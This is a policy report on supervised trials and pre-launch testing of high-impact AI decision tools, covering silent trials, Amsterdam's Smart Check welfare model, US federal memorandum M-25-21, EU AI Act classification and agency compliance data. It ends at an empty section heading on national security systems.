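# Supervised testing before launch: what policies require of high-impact AI systems

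## What a supervised trial stage is

A supervised trial is a time-limited test of an AI system, in real or near-real conditions, before it enters ordinary use. Someone with the power to stop the trial watches the results and judges them against stated criteria. Drug makers have worked this way for decades, but the practice is newer in AI and varies much more.

This report covers AI systems that US policy calls "high-impact", meaning that their output is a main basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights, safety or access to services. One example is a tool that helps decide who gets a loan or a hospital bed. European law has a near equivalent, "high-risk". "Launch" here means the moment when such a system enters ordinary use, which legal texts variously call deployment, placing on the market or putting into service.

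Many policies require some test before launch. Fewer address trials in real conditions, and some of those allow trials without requiring them. Rules that forbid launch until a system has passed such a trial are the rarest, and are concentrated in driverless vehicles and medical devices.

### From stored data to launch

In an invented example, an office decides 100 claims for disability benefit a week. Clerks read each claim and send doubtful ones to an investigator, who may ask for bank statements or medical records while the claimant waits for the money. The office buys a tool that flags doubtful claims. It could put the tool into full use next Monday or introduce it in stages.

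The cheapest stage is a test on stored data. The office runs the tool over 1,000 old claims that investigators have already examined, so the right answer for each is on file. Suppose half of the claims were seriously wrong, and the tool flags 80% of those and 20% of the sound ones. It then produces 400 correct flags and 100 mistaken ones, so four in five flags are right. The office can repeat the test as often as it likes and compare the results for men and women, or for different diagnoses, without delaying any claims.

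That file is unrepresentative because investigators examined only claims that a clerk had already found odd. Among the 100 ordinary claims that arrive in a week, perhaps five are seriously wrong. At the same error rates, the tool flags four of those five and 19 of the 95 sound claims, so only about one in six of its 23 flags is right. An analyst could calculate this beforehand if the office knew the true share of bad claims, but it does not, because it investigates only suspicious ones. The 20% false-alarm rate may not hold either, since every sound claim on file had looked odd to a clerk. Hospitals face a similar gap. According to *TRIAGE*, an article on assessing medical AI, time pressure, incomplete patient information and interrupted work can make a system much less reliable in practice than its score on stored cases suggests.

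A silent trial, also called shadow mode, runs the tool on live claims but hides its output. Each week the tool scores the 100 new claims, the scores go into a sealed file, and the clerks work as before. The office learns how many flags a normal week brings and whether new claims have gaps that the old files did not. According to *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research*, shadow-mode data reflect the real mix of cases and the real workflow, which older data may miss. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation*, which sets out a path for testing a heart-drug model, also includes tracking how often the model encounters patients it cannot handle. For the benefits tool, such a case might be a claim based on an illness that appears nowhere in the old files.

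Because the clerks never see the flags, the tool doesn't influence their decisions, so the office can also use those decisions as a comparator, the existing process against which it measures the tool. But when the tool flags a claim that a clerk has passed without question, one of them is wrong, and only an investigator can find out which. The office therefore has to pay for extra investigations, including some of claims that neither the tool nor a clerk flagged.

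Much of the writing on silent trials comes from medicine, and even there the method is unsettled. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* (Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) found no formal guidelines for conducting one in a health setting. Another review, *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, calls the phase useful but not yet standardised. Two hospitals that both report a silent trial may therefore have followed rather different procedures.

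A supervised live trial shows how people use the scores, which nobody can learn while the scores are sealed. The clerk now sees each flag and decides whether to call in an investigator. One clerk may dismiss most of the 23 weekly flags, including the four good ones, while another may pass on all 23 and give the investigators more cases than they can handle. The same tool can therefore have very different results for claimants. This is why *High Time for Pathology AI* warns that silent running cannot directly establish any saving in pathologists' workload or reporting time. The atrial fibrillation article also puts studies of users after the silent stage, to examine overrides and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The live trial is also the first stage at which the tool can hurt someone, because a mistaken flag now holds up a real payment.

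If that goes well, the office might try a limited release. One team, which handles 20 of the 100 weekly claims, starts using the tool as ordinary software, and the people who ran the trial step back. The office then finds out how clerks treat flags once the novelty has worn off and nobody is taking notes. There is also time for slower consequences to appear, such as appeals, or advisers working out which answers on the form trigger a flag. At launch the tool covers all 100 claims, so the office loses its comparison group unless it keeps handling some claims without the tool. Monitoring has to continue after launch, partly because the product may change. *Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology* advises laboratories to consider fresh validation after any change to a system's model, instructions, interface or permissions.

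Published versions of this sequence differ in their stages. The anatomic pathology article goes from silent running to a "real-world pilot" with human approval, limited privileges and a tested fallback, then to full deployment. Its pilot combines the live trial and the limited release. The atrial fibrillation article has six stages, including a randomised trial that compares AI-assisted with conventional prescribing before the system goes into general use. The order is much the same in all of them, with exposure to real cases increasing only after a less exposed stage has gone well.

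### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Something close to the invented office exists in Amsterdam. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to pick out welfare applications for investigation. Its developers trained it on 3,400 past investigations and gave it 15 characteristics of each applicant, leaving out gender, nationality and age, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* reports that more than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", while the city's caseworkers had been flagging only about 7% of people. The investigative newsroom obtained the model's code and its aggregate results for the article.

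The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and experts re-investigated the flagged ones with no consequences for the applicants. This served a similar purpose to a silent trial, although the model was scoring applications that had already come in. Applicants without Dutch citizenship were 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch citizens, and applicants with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. The team changed the weights of different groups in the training data, and most of that gap disappeared. The city had also measured its caseworkers' mistakes, which fell more heavily on women and Dutch nationals. By then the model looked fairer than the caseworkers, and it was 20% more accurate in internal tests.

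Then the city used the model on live applications, from June to August 2023 according to Lighthouse Reports. The bias returned in the opposite direction. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch applicants. The model also sent more people to investigation, but the chance that an investigation was warranted barely changed. Lighthouse Reports attributes part of this to a threshold set too low, as one would expect with a model trained on data full of suspicious cases. The city could have fixed that by raising the threshold. The reversed bias is harder to explain. Chance may account for some of the change, because the nearly 1,600 applications the model processed make small samples once they are split into groups.

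Accounts of the live stage conflict on whether caseworkers kept screening applications while the model ran. The Pulitzer Center article says a human reviewed each application alongside the model. Lighthouse Reports found that the model had fully replaced the caseworkers' screening. If Lighthouse is right, the city learned that its model did badly but could no longer check whether its caseworkers would have done worse on the same applications. Rutger Groot Wassink, who was responsible for social affairs in the city government, stopped the project at the end of that November, and Amsterdam went back to having caseworkers screen applications.

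### Two meanings of "supervised"

Supervision can mean that people check a system's output, or that an authority oversees the trial itself by approving the plan beforehand and keeping the power to halt it. Smart Check was closely supervised in the first sense. *Researchworthiness*, the system's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, says that one enforcement employee checked whether a flagged application deserved investigation, another investigated it, and an employee of a different department made the final decision. But the city designed the trial, chose what to measure and decided when to stop.

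The clerk who checks flags is part of what the trial tests, so the results reflect the tool and the clerk together, and a diligent clerk can make a poor tool look good. An overseeing authority is outside the trial and can ask whether it was worth running. A trial can have either kind of supervision without the other. A regulator may let a company test a car with nobody at the wheel, and an agency may have staff confirm every flag without answering to any outsider for how it runs the trial.

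*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), a memorandum from the White House budget office, directs US federal agencies to provide human oversight of high-impact AI but does not assign an outside body to approve their tests. A system can still count as high-impact if a person checks its output. In the European Union, Article 60 of the AI Act requires a national market surveillance authority (the body that enforces product rules) to approve the plan before a developer tries a high-risk system on real cases.

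### Three kinds of rule

A legal text that mentions testing before launch may be doing one of three quite different things.

A policy may impose a duty to test, which means the agency or company must carry out some test but largely chooses the method. Vought's memorandum, for example, requires testing that reflects expected real-world outcomes but sets no score that a system has to reach. For the benefits office, a good test on stored data might be enough.

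A policy may permit a trial without requiring one. Article 60 of the AI Act says developers "may" test a high-risk system in real conditions before launch. The company that makes the benefits tool could try it on live claims for some months, or skip the trial and go straight to the legal checks required before a sale. The permission and the main duties also start on different dates. Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including real-world testing and conformity assessment provisions* dates the permission from 2 August 2026, whereas the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the obligations for high-risk systems.

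A policy may instead require the system to pass a trial, so that the developer cannot launch it until it has met a standard in real or near-real use. Neither the US memorandum nor Article 60 requires this of the benefits tool. Even in medicine, where trials are traditional, the duty is limited. *Transforming sepsis management* cites evaluations which found that prospective clinical trials, which follow new patients forward in time, support fewer than 10% of the AI devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration.

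| Kind of rule | Policies |
|---|---|
| Duty to test | US federal agencies' own AI; EU conformity assessment; Canada; South Korea; China; Vietnam |
| Permission to run a trial | EU real-world testing; EU regulatory sandboxes; US government testing of frontier models (voluntary) |
| Duty to pass a trial | California's permits for driverless vehicles; medical-device rules, for some devices |

Some of these fit loosely. South Korea, China and Vietnam use filings and certificates alongside tests or instead of them. Government testing of frontier models (general-purpose models at or near the limit of current capability) is classed under permission mainly because no developer has a standing duty to take part.

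Two terms in the table need a definition. A regulatory sandbox is a programme in which a regulator guides and supervises the development or testing of a product for a limited time. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened the first in 2016, for financial products (Buscemi, Simonetto and colleagues, *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes*, 2025). Companies join the AI Act's version by choice. A conformity assessment is a check that a product meets the legal requirements before anyone sells or uses it. Under the AI Act, the developer often does this check itself (Portuguese government, *Certification and Conformity Assessment*). It covers matters such as record-keeping and data governance that no trial would test.

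A pilot is a limited early use of a system, usually to learn whether it is useful, with no legal requirement for a pass or fail decision. In practice, people use the word loosely. Amsterdam called its live stage a pilot, although the team had two criteria in mind and the city stopped when the model met neither. The label has legal consequences in US federal policy, where Vought exempted small, short pilots from the minimum safeguards for high-impact AI, including testing, if the agency's chief AI officer certifies the pilot, people can opt in or out when possible, and the agency still applies the safeguards where practicable.

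## How a system is classed as high-impact

The testing requirement applies only once a system has been classed as high-impact. In the United States, the federal agency that wants to use the system decides how to class it, while in the European Union the company that develops it does. If they decide that it isn't high-impact, they can skip the test, and perhaps nobody else will review the decision. Since this gives both a reason to choose the lower label, it matters a lot how the criteria are worded and who checks the decision.

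### The US test

Vought's memorandum, known as M-25-21, covers AI that federal agencies develop, buy or use. It does not apply to national security systems, and intelligence agencies are exempt from its rules on high-impact AI. Its definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules written by people. A program written to flag every claim without a signature at the benefits office would not count as AI, but a tool that had learned from past investigations which claims look doubtful would.

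AI is high-impact when its output "serves as a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on any of the following:

- the civil rights, civil liberties or privacy of a person or organisation
- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programmes
- access to critical government resources or services
- human health and safety
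- critical infrastructure or public safety
- strategic assets or resources, including high-value property and classified information

Few important decisions that a government makes about a person fall outside all six areas. Most disputes are therefore likely to be about the term "principal basis", which the memorandum doesn't define. In a footnote, Vought wrote that AI can be part of a process in one of these areas without being high-impact, as long as its output is not a principal basis for the decision. The word "a" means a decision can have several principal bases, so a system's flag could count as one alongside the clerk's own reading of the claim. *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), from the think tank Brookings, gives the wording as "the principal basis", which would allow only one. An agency that read the rule that way would class fewer systems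 as high-impact.

The memorandum also lists 15 categories of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact. They include traffic control, robots that could seriously injure someone, medical diagnosis, crime forecasting, and the hiring and firing of federal employees. One category covers applications for federal benefits and the detection of fraud against government services. A use that is not on the list can still meet the definition.

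An agency official can rebut the presumption by notifying the agency's chief AI officer in writing that a particular use does not meet the definition. The chief AI officer keeps a central record of these findings, can reverse them at any time, and must give them to the White House budget office on request. No one outside the agency has to approve a finding before it takes effect. The agency must publish a summary of each finding and its justification, so far as law and government policy allow.

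The list's opening sentence limits the presumption to AI that already serves as a principal basis for a decision. Read literally, this would let an official who thought a fraud detector was not a principal basis treat it as outside the list and write nothing down. The presumption would then have almost no effect, because most rebuttals would argue that the AI is not a principal basis. The more sensible reading is that every use in a listed category needs a written rebuttal, but an agency in a hurry could find support for the literal one.

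A human check does not by itself take a system out of the high-impact category, but it can affect the classification indirectly, because a clerk who reads the whole file and forms a separate view relies less on the flag. In the benefits office, the flag is clearly a principal basis for referrals if the clerk refers every flagged case, but hardly a basis at all if the clerk dismisses most of them. The agency would need a live trial to find out how its clerks treat flags, yet it must classify the tool before it knows whether testing is required.

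### The EU test

Article 6 of the AI Act sets out two ways an AI system can be classed as high-risk. The first covers systems that are products regulated by the EU laws listed in Annex I, such as those on medical devices, or safety components of such products. These systems are high-risk if the product needs a conformity assessment by an outside body.

The other route is through Annex III, which lists uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. Unlike the US list, this one is exhaustive, so a system in one of these areas is high-risk only if the annex names its particular use. Under essential services, for example, Annex III names AI that public authorities use to evaluate people's eligibility for benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or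 reclaim those benefits.

A system's classification depends on its "intended purpose", meaning the use that the developer describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) warn that excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service is not enough if the marketing promotes them. A buyer can also take on the developer's duties. If the benefits office bought a general-purpose chatbot and used it to judge claims, the office would become responsible for the resulting high-risk system. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. According to Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor, the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026.

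Some Annex III systems qualify for an exception because they do not materially influence decisions. Under Article 6(3), the developer can claim it for a system intended to do one of four things:

- perform a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents into fixed folders
- improve the result of work that a person has already finished
- detect departures from past patterns of decisions, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
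- prepare for an assessment, for example by finding the relevant law

The European Commission reads all four narrowly. In its view, scoring or ranking material goes beyond a procedural task, and making a recommendation about a particular case goes beyond preparing for an assessment. A developer cannot split a system into harmless-looking modules and claim the exception for each if together they influence the decision. The exception also does not apply to any system that profiles people, that is, uses personal data to evaluate things such as their economic situation, reliability or behaviour.

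Human involvement matters even less here than in the US test. The Commission holds that involving a person in the process cannot change a system's purpose, and so cannot take its use out of Annex III. The person's role matters only as evidence that the system's task fits one of the four conditions.

The developer assesses its own system, documents the reasons for its classification before launch and enters the system in an EU database. A market surveillance authority can ask for that document, re-examine the classification and order the developer to comply with the high-risk rules. It can also fine a developer that classified its system as not high-risk to avoid those rules. American agencies face no comparable fine under M-25-21.

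### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus, did not change the uses in Annex III or the four conditions. Its changes to classification mostly concern products. AI that only assists users, improves performance, adds convenience or checks quality in ways unrelated to safety no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A product that needs outside assessment only because of risks such as radio interference no longer meets the test. The regulation also moved machinery to a part of Annex I where sector laws, rather than the AI Act directly, will impose most of the requirements.

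Only the new dates affect the benefits tool. The high-risk rules will apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 and to products from 2 August 2028. They won't apply to a system already in use by then unless its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A benefits office that launched its tool in 2026 and didn't significantly change the design could therefore run it for nearly four years before the high-risk requirements applied.

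### The benefits tool under both tests

Suppose a US federal agency runs the benefits office. The tool flags claims that may be fraudulent, so the agency must presume it is high-impact. An official who wants to rebut the presumption must say which decision the flag supports. If the flag supports the decision to pay or refuse a claim, the official can argue that the real basis is the bank statements and medical records an investigator collects later, and that the flag only prompted the investigation. If the flag supports the decision to investigate, that argument is much weaker, especially where clerks usually follow the flags.

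The second view seems closer to the text, since Vought's definition covers "decisions or actions" and an investigation delays the claimant's money. But the official who writes the rebuttal chooses how to frame it, so two agencies could classify the same tool differently. The memorandum would not apply if a state or city ran the office for its own benefits scheme.

The answer is clearer in the EU because the European Commission uses almost the same tool as an example. The tool in the Commission's example checks applications for benefits such as sickness pay, flags signs of fraud and passes the flagged cases to a person, who assesses whether the claim is fraudulent. The Commission classes it as high-risk because a flag determines whether an applicant faces further scrutiny, delay or possible refusal. On this view, a delay in payment affects access to the benefit, whatever the investigator decides.

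The exception would not help either. Flagging a particular case means evaluating it, which is more than a preparatory task, and using personal data to predict whether a claimant is reliable probably counts as profiling. Amsterdam's Smart Check would very likely have been high-risk for the same reasons.

The US test is stricter for some tools. Suppose the office used AI only to translate claims written in a foreign language. The US list includes translation for interactions that directly inform an agency's decision, so an official would have to explain why the translator was not high-impact. The Commission's draft exempts the translation of benefit applications because it is a necessary step but does not decide eligibility. That seems too lenient for a disability claim, where one mistranslated symptom could change the outcome.

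The draft also exempts a tool that summarises medical reports, provided that the case handler must review the relevant information in the reports before deciding. The exemption therefore depends on an instruction that busy case handlers may not follow. If they read only the summary, the tool influences decisions far more than its classification implies, and the office may not discover this without watching them work.

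### Evidence from relabelled systems

US agencies publish yearly inventories of their AI uses, so outsiders can see some changes of label. The 2024 inventories used the Biden administration's category, "rights- or safety-impacting", which covered AI that controlled or significantly influenced an outcome. The 2025 inventories used the new high-impact test. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the two years by agency and name. Of the uses with the earlier label, 175 (85%) became high-impact. Another 32 lost their special status, including nine law-enforcement uses at the Justice Department. Tools that sort threats at FBI field offices were also downgraded. Eight uses gained special status for the first time, including some in healthcare billing and diagnosis.

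Most labels appear to have survived the change of administration, but these figures cover only part of the inventory. Agencies had flagged 351 uses in 2024, and the matched cases account for about 207 of them. The other 144 or so may have ended, changed name or lost their label, and the inventories often lack the ID numbers needed to tell which. The number of flagged uses rose to 445 in 2025, while their share of all reported uses fell from 16.5% to 12.3%. The lower share is weak evidence that agencies avoided the label, because the inventory grew by 69% and many of the uses reported in 2025 were for back-office work.

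In more than half of the downgrades, the agency said the output was not the principal basis for a decision. Agencies may be honestly applying a narrower rule, since a tool can significantly influence a decision without being a principal basis for it. That explanation is less reassuring for the FBI tools, because sorting threats helps determine which ones agents pursue first, much as a benefits flag determines whose claim goes to an investigator. An agency that considers only the final decision will tend to miss the influence of a tool used at the start of the process.

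The test had not changed since the previous inventory, so it does not explain the changes in April 2026. Agencies had until 3 April to put the required safeguards in place for their high-impact AI or stop using it. FedScoop, a government technology news site, found in *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* that the Energy Department had removed the high-impact label from the only two deployed systems that had it, Microsoft's Copilot Studio and Copilot for Microsoft 365, both used at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) removed the label from an AI-powered records management system. Without the label, the agencies no longer had to apply the safeguards to these systems.

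The timing is suspicious, but a deadline can also prompt an agency to properly review labels it had assigned out of caution. The original labels may well have been wrong, since a general office assistant or a records system is not an obvious basis for decisions about anyone's rights or safety. But that depends on how staff use the products. Using an assistant to recommend which job applicant to reject is different from using it to draft meeting notes. Energy did not respond to FedScoop's questions, and the EPA spoke only in general terms about routine checks to determine risk levels.

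Other agencies' choices suggest that labelling is inconsistent as well as open to abuse. The Department of Veterans Affairs kept the label on 90 deployed uses, including tools that help review colonoscopies and breast exams. It moved four others back to an earlier stage or retired them, which also ended the duty to comply but took the tools out of ordinary use. The Labor Department listed one high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information. The National Science Foundation, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Small Business Administration identified none.

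On this evidence, the Energy and EPA changes are more likely to be corrections than avoidance, but avoidance is a more serious worry for the law-enforcement downgrades. The published justifications are the best way to check either judgement, because a reader can compare the stated reason with what the tool does. Outsiders will have less information in Europe. The European Union still requires developers to register exempted systems, but it cut two items from the registration form, including the short summary of why the developer considers the system exempt. The developer must still write a full assessment, which national authorities can request.

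## Testing by the agency that will use the system: the US federal rules

A US federal agency that classes a system as high-impact must put seven safeguards in place, and the same agency judges whether it has done so. Vought's memorandum, M-25-21, requires two of them, a test and an impact assessment, before launch. The other five, which mostly apply once the system is running, are monitoring, training for the staff who operate it, human oversight, a way for people to appeal, and a channel for feedback.

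Suppose that a federal agency runs the benefits office and has accepted that its fraud-flagging tool is high-impact.

### The test

The first of the testing clause's two sentences requires agencies to develop pre-deployment testing and prepare risk-reduction plans that must "reflect expected real-world outcomes" and identify the benefits the agency expects. Vought set no minimum number of cases, duration or pass mark, and did not say whether the staff who will use the system must take part. The benefits agency could run its 1,000 old claims through the tool in an afternoon or run a silent trial for six months. Its risk-reduction plan might be a rule that no flag may delay a payment by more than two weeks.

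A careful official could cite the phrase about real-world outcomes to argue that a test on the old claims alone falls short of the clause. Four in five flags were right on those claims, but only about one in six would be right in an ordinary week. An agency that reported only the first figure would not know what to expect from its tool.

The second sentence covers agencies that can't inspect the system they are buying. This is common. Brookings found that contractors had helped to develop 72% of the fully deployed uses whose origin agencies disclosed. A vendor may refuse to share its code, model or data, but the agency must still test the system. Vought suggests that it instead query the service and observe the outputs, or give the vendor test data and get the results back.

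An agency that queries the service itself controls the test. Its staff can submit pairs of invented claims that differ only in the claimant's sex or diagnosis, then resubmit them a month later to check whether the vendor has changed the model. But if the test includes real claims, staff cannot tell whether the model was trained on them, and a high score would prove little if it was.

Sending data to the vendor is the weaker method because the company with the most to gain from a good score then runs the test. The agency can partly protect itself by withholding the investigators' findings and marking the answers itself. But once the vendor has the claims, it can adjust its model to suit them, which makes them less useful for later tests. In the part of the memorandum on buying AI, Vought encourages but does not require agencies to test purchased systems in real-world conditions and to check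 that vendors are not training on the test data, both "where practicable".

### From the assessment to the signature

The agency must complete a written impact assessment before launch and update it periodically. The assessment covers the tool's purpose, the quality of its data, its possible effects on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties, its costs and savings, and a schedule for reassessment. It must also compare the tool's expected benefit with the agency's existing process, a comparison the testing clause does not require. For the benefits office, the existing process would be clerks working without flags. The agency may support the comparison with figures or "qualitative analysis", so a paragraph explaining why the tool should save time would probably be enough.

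An agency employee who took no part in developing the system must then review the assessment and identify concerns or gaps. The agency adds the reviewer's comments to the file and shows them to whoever will accept the risk. The reviewer has no veto and does not have to repeat the test. The memorandum also does not require the reviewer to come from a separate chain of command, so the reviewer and the developers could report to the same manager.

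In the last step, an official signs to accept the risk. Vought wants this decision made at "the lowest appropriate level" and, in a footnote, encourages agencies to choose someone accountable for what the AI is supposed to achieve. In the benefits office, that might be the head of the fraud unit. She knows the claims and would have to answer for the tool if it went wrong. She may also have fraud targets to meet and a contract she has already paid for. If the reviewer points out that five flags in six will be mistaken, she has to see the comment, but she can sign without replying to it.

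Amsterdam supervised its own trial of Smart Check too, and the city stopped when the results were bad. So self-supervision can work, but it depends on an official who is willing to give up a project. Under M-25-21, the White House budget office (OMB) can demand an agency's records and hold periodic reviews, but it does not approve the test or the launch. Vought states in a footnote that the memorandum "does not create rights or obligations for the public", so a claimant whose payment stopped because of an untested tool would have to rely on another law.

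Inspectors general, the watchdogs attached to federal agencies, partly substitute for an outside supervisor. They can recommend changes but not block a launch, and they usually get involved after the fact. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) describes a case at the Small Business Administration, which had reported no high-impact uses. Its inspector general concluded that the agency needed to classify high-impact uses better and needed an AI governance board. M-25-21 had required major agencies to convene such a board by July 2025, more than a year earlier.

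Agencies also need staff to supervise their own tests. Langevin (2026), in *Who Governs Government AI?*, found that some chief AI officers have technical expertise and a team, while others hold the post temporarily or alongside unrelated work. One small agency, which supervises offenders in the community, was still writing its procedures for high-impact AI when it published its compliance plan. The human oversight that M-25-21 requires after launch is also under pressure. An IT official at the Department of Agriculture said it was untenable because of cuts, according to *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* (Will, 2026). An agency without enough people to check a tool's output is unlikely to have enough to run a long trial of it.

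### Waivers and switching off

An agency's chief AI officer can waive any of the seven safeguards, including the test, for a particular system. The officer must first assess that system's risks and find, in writing, that meeting the requirement would either increase overall risk to safety or rights, or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The first ground might apply if months of testing would keep a life-saving tool out of use in an emergency. The second is broader, and an agency with a large backlog of benefit claims could try to use it.

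The officer cannot delegate the waiver decision, must certify each year that the waiver is still valid, and must report it to OMB within 30 days, though OMB does not have to agree. The agency must also publish a summary with its reasons. Under OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), an agency must disclose how many requirements it waived for a system even if it keeps that system out of its public inventory.

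Agencies have rarely used their power to grant waivers. FedScoop found one in the Energy Department's inventory, which waived the independent review for a Los Alamos National Laboratory tool that searches documents for lessons learned. The department had also labelled the tool as not high-impact, so it did not need a waiver. One likely reason waivers are rare is that they create work and attract attention, whereas an agency that leaves an answer blank in its inventory has nothing to justify or renew.

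An agency must "safely discontinue" a high-impact system that does not comply and has no waiver. But complying only requires the agency to carry out the safeguards, which include running the test, whatever the result. The benefits agency could find that most flags are wrong, record this in the assessment, obtain the signature and launch. The memorandum's introduction does say that an agency must stop using AI if "proper risk mitigation is not possible". This would cover a tool that no plan could make acceptable, but the agency also makes that judgement.

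### What changed from the 2024 rules

M-25-21 replaced M-24-10, which the Biden administration issued in March 2024. The two memos have much in common, including their wording on substitute tests, but they differ on what a test must show.

| | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Test conditions | As close as possible to those of actual use | Testing and plans that reflect expected real-world outcomes |
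| Result needed | Expected benefits and sufficient reduction of risk; otherwise the agency should not use the AI | None stated |
| If the vendor withholds the model | Query the service, or send data to the vendor | Same |
| Independent review | The chief AI officer, an oversight board or a testing office checks that the system works and that benefits outweigh risks | Someone in the agency who took no part in development looks for concerns or gaps |
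| Repeat testing | At least once a year and after significant changes | Periodic testing where feasible; the agency schedules reassessments |
| Extra time | Up to one year, if OMB agrees | No provision |
| Risk acceptance | No signature required | Signature of the person accepting the risk |

Under the older clause, a test of the benefits tool on the 1,000 investigated claims would have looked clearly inadequate, since it involves neither an ordinary week's claims nor a clerk. M-24-10 also encouraged agencies to use pilots and limited releases as the last stage of testing before a wider launch. M-25-21 mentions pilots only as an exemption from the safeguards.

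M-24-10, however, did not quite require AI systems to pass a trial. It said that an agency "should not" use AI that failed testing, but used "must" for firmer duties. Those duties were to test the AI adequately to ensure that it would work in its real setting, and to have an independent office confirm that its benefits outweighed its risks. Together, these provisions came close to requiring a pass, but the agency still chose the standard and assessed its own results.

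Langevin describes the change as a move from precaution to weighing benefits against risks, with someone openly accepting the remaining risk. That seems right, and the signature improves on the older text because it ties a particular official to the decision. Her account of the waivers is less convincing. The Biden administration's M-24-10 has the same two grounds in the same words, though she calls the new memorandum's "unacceptable impediment" ground broader and more permissive. The new memorandum did drop other protections she lists, including a duty to look for and reduce discrimination by AI that affects people's rights, and a right in some cases to opt out.

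The stricter clause was in force so briefly that its effect is hard to judge. Agencies had to comply with M-24-10 by 1 December 2024, but OMB granted year-long extensions for 206 uses, according to BABL AI's *Federal Agencies Double AI Use Cases in 2024*. Agencies had flagged 351 uses that year as affecting rights or safety, so the extensions may have covered more than half of them. Agencies cited independent evaluation as one of their difficulties. Vought replaced the memorandum in April 2025, before those extensions ran out, and gave agencies another year.

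### Compliance after the deadline

FedScoop asked 28 agencies how they had met the April 2026 deadline. The Labor Department said it had paused or discontinued every use that did not meet the requirements. NASA also claimed compliance, but its inventory showed that the independent review of its one high-impact use was not complete and that monitoring was still in development. The State Department gave no information about appeals for either of its remaining high-impact uses. The Environmental Protection Agency had one deployed high-impact use that did not yet meet all the requirements. The departments of Justice, Homeland Security, Commerce, Transportation, and Health and Human Services neither replied nor published an update.

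Veterans Affairs reported 215 of the government's 445 high-impact uses, the most of any agency. They include a voice bot for its call centres and software that summarises clinical data, according to GovExec (2026). Around the deadline, the department improved on its earlier entries by filling in all nine risk-management answers for the 90 high-impact uses it had in operation, after taking four others out of use. Sorelle Friedler, who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, had complained in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* that the department's 2025 inventory contained less information about risk management than the previous one.

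The best government-wide source is the 2025 inventory that OMB compiled from agencies' reports. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* tabulates the answers for the 445 high-impact uses. Agencies reported that testing was done for 45 of them and in progress for 82, and gave no answer for 318. They had completed an independent review for 37 and set up an appeal process for 16.

These figures make compliance look worse than it was, because OMB required answers only for high-impact uses in full deployment. Agencies could leave the fields blank for systems still in development or in a pilot. A fair measure would be the share of deployed uses that had finished testing, but AI Analytics does not split the answers by stage. Its figures allow a rough upper limit. If every answer came from a deployed use, there were at least 127 such uses, and at most 35% of them had finished testing.

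The true share was probably lower. Veterans Affairs added its risk-management answers only around the deadline, so the 94 high-impact uses it had previously listed as deployed were probably among the blanks. Including them raises the number of deployed uses to at least 221 and lowers the share with finished tests to about 20% at most. Brookings calculated that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked some required information. That fits this estimate if Brookings counted "in progress" as missing, which it probably did, since the 127 uses with an answer about testing already make up 29% of all 445.

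Either way, few deployed systems had a finished test on record as the deadline approached. If Veterans Affairs answered "yes" on testing for all 90 uses in its update, the number with finished tests would have tripled, from 45 to 135. FedScoop reports that the department completed the fields but does not give its answers.

Agencies report whether they have conducted pre-deployment testing by choosing from a list of answers on a form, which has no field for the method, the number of cases or the result. An afternoon of testing on old claims and a six-month silent trial could both be reported as "yes". A blank answer is also ambiguous, because the agency may have tested the system and failed to report it.

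The Department of Homeland Security, which had 55 high-impact uses in the 2025 inventory, updated its entries in July. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) found that the department had completed most of the risk-management answers, but that some had disappeared. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), one of its agencies, moved a tool that reads licence plates back to pilot status and deleted its answers, all of which had been "in progress". According to the department's records, the tool went into operation in September 2025. Customs and Border Protection removed the high-impact label from an identity app for travellers, along with the answers it had given, and did not publish the reason that M-25-21 normally requires.

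ICE also retired a tool called Hurricane Score, which it had used since 2019 to rate from one to five how likely a person was to abscond while an immigration case was pending. The rules may have worked as intended here, by leading an agency to give up a system it could not justify, but the department did not answer FedScoop's questions and the reason may have been different. In *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law*, Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) judged in October that the department and ICE had failed to meet even the administration's minimal transparency standards.

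The number of uses that need a test may also shrink. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports that the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, advised that AI supporting the evaluation of job applicants is probably not high-impact. This is surprising because M-25-21 lists pre-employment screening among the uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact. An agency that follows the advice can skip the test and the independent review.

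### Weapons and other national security systems

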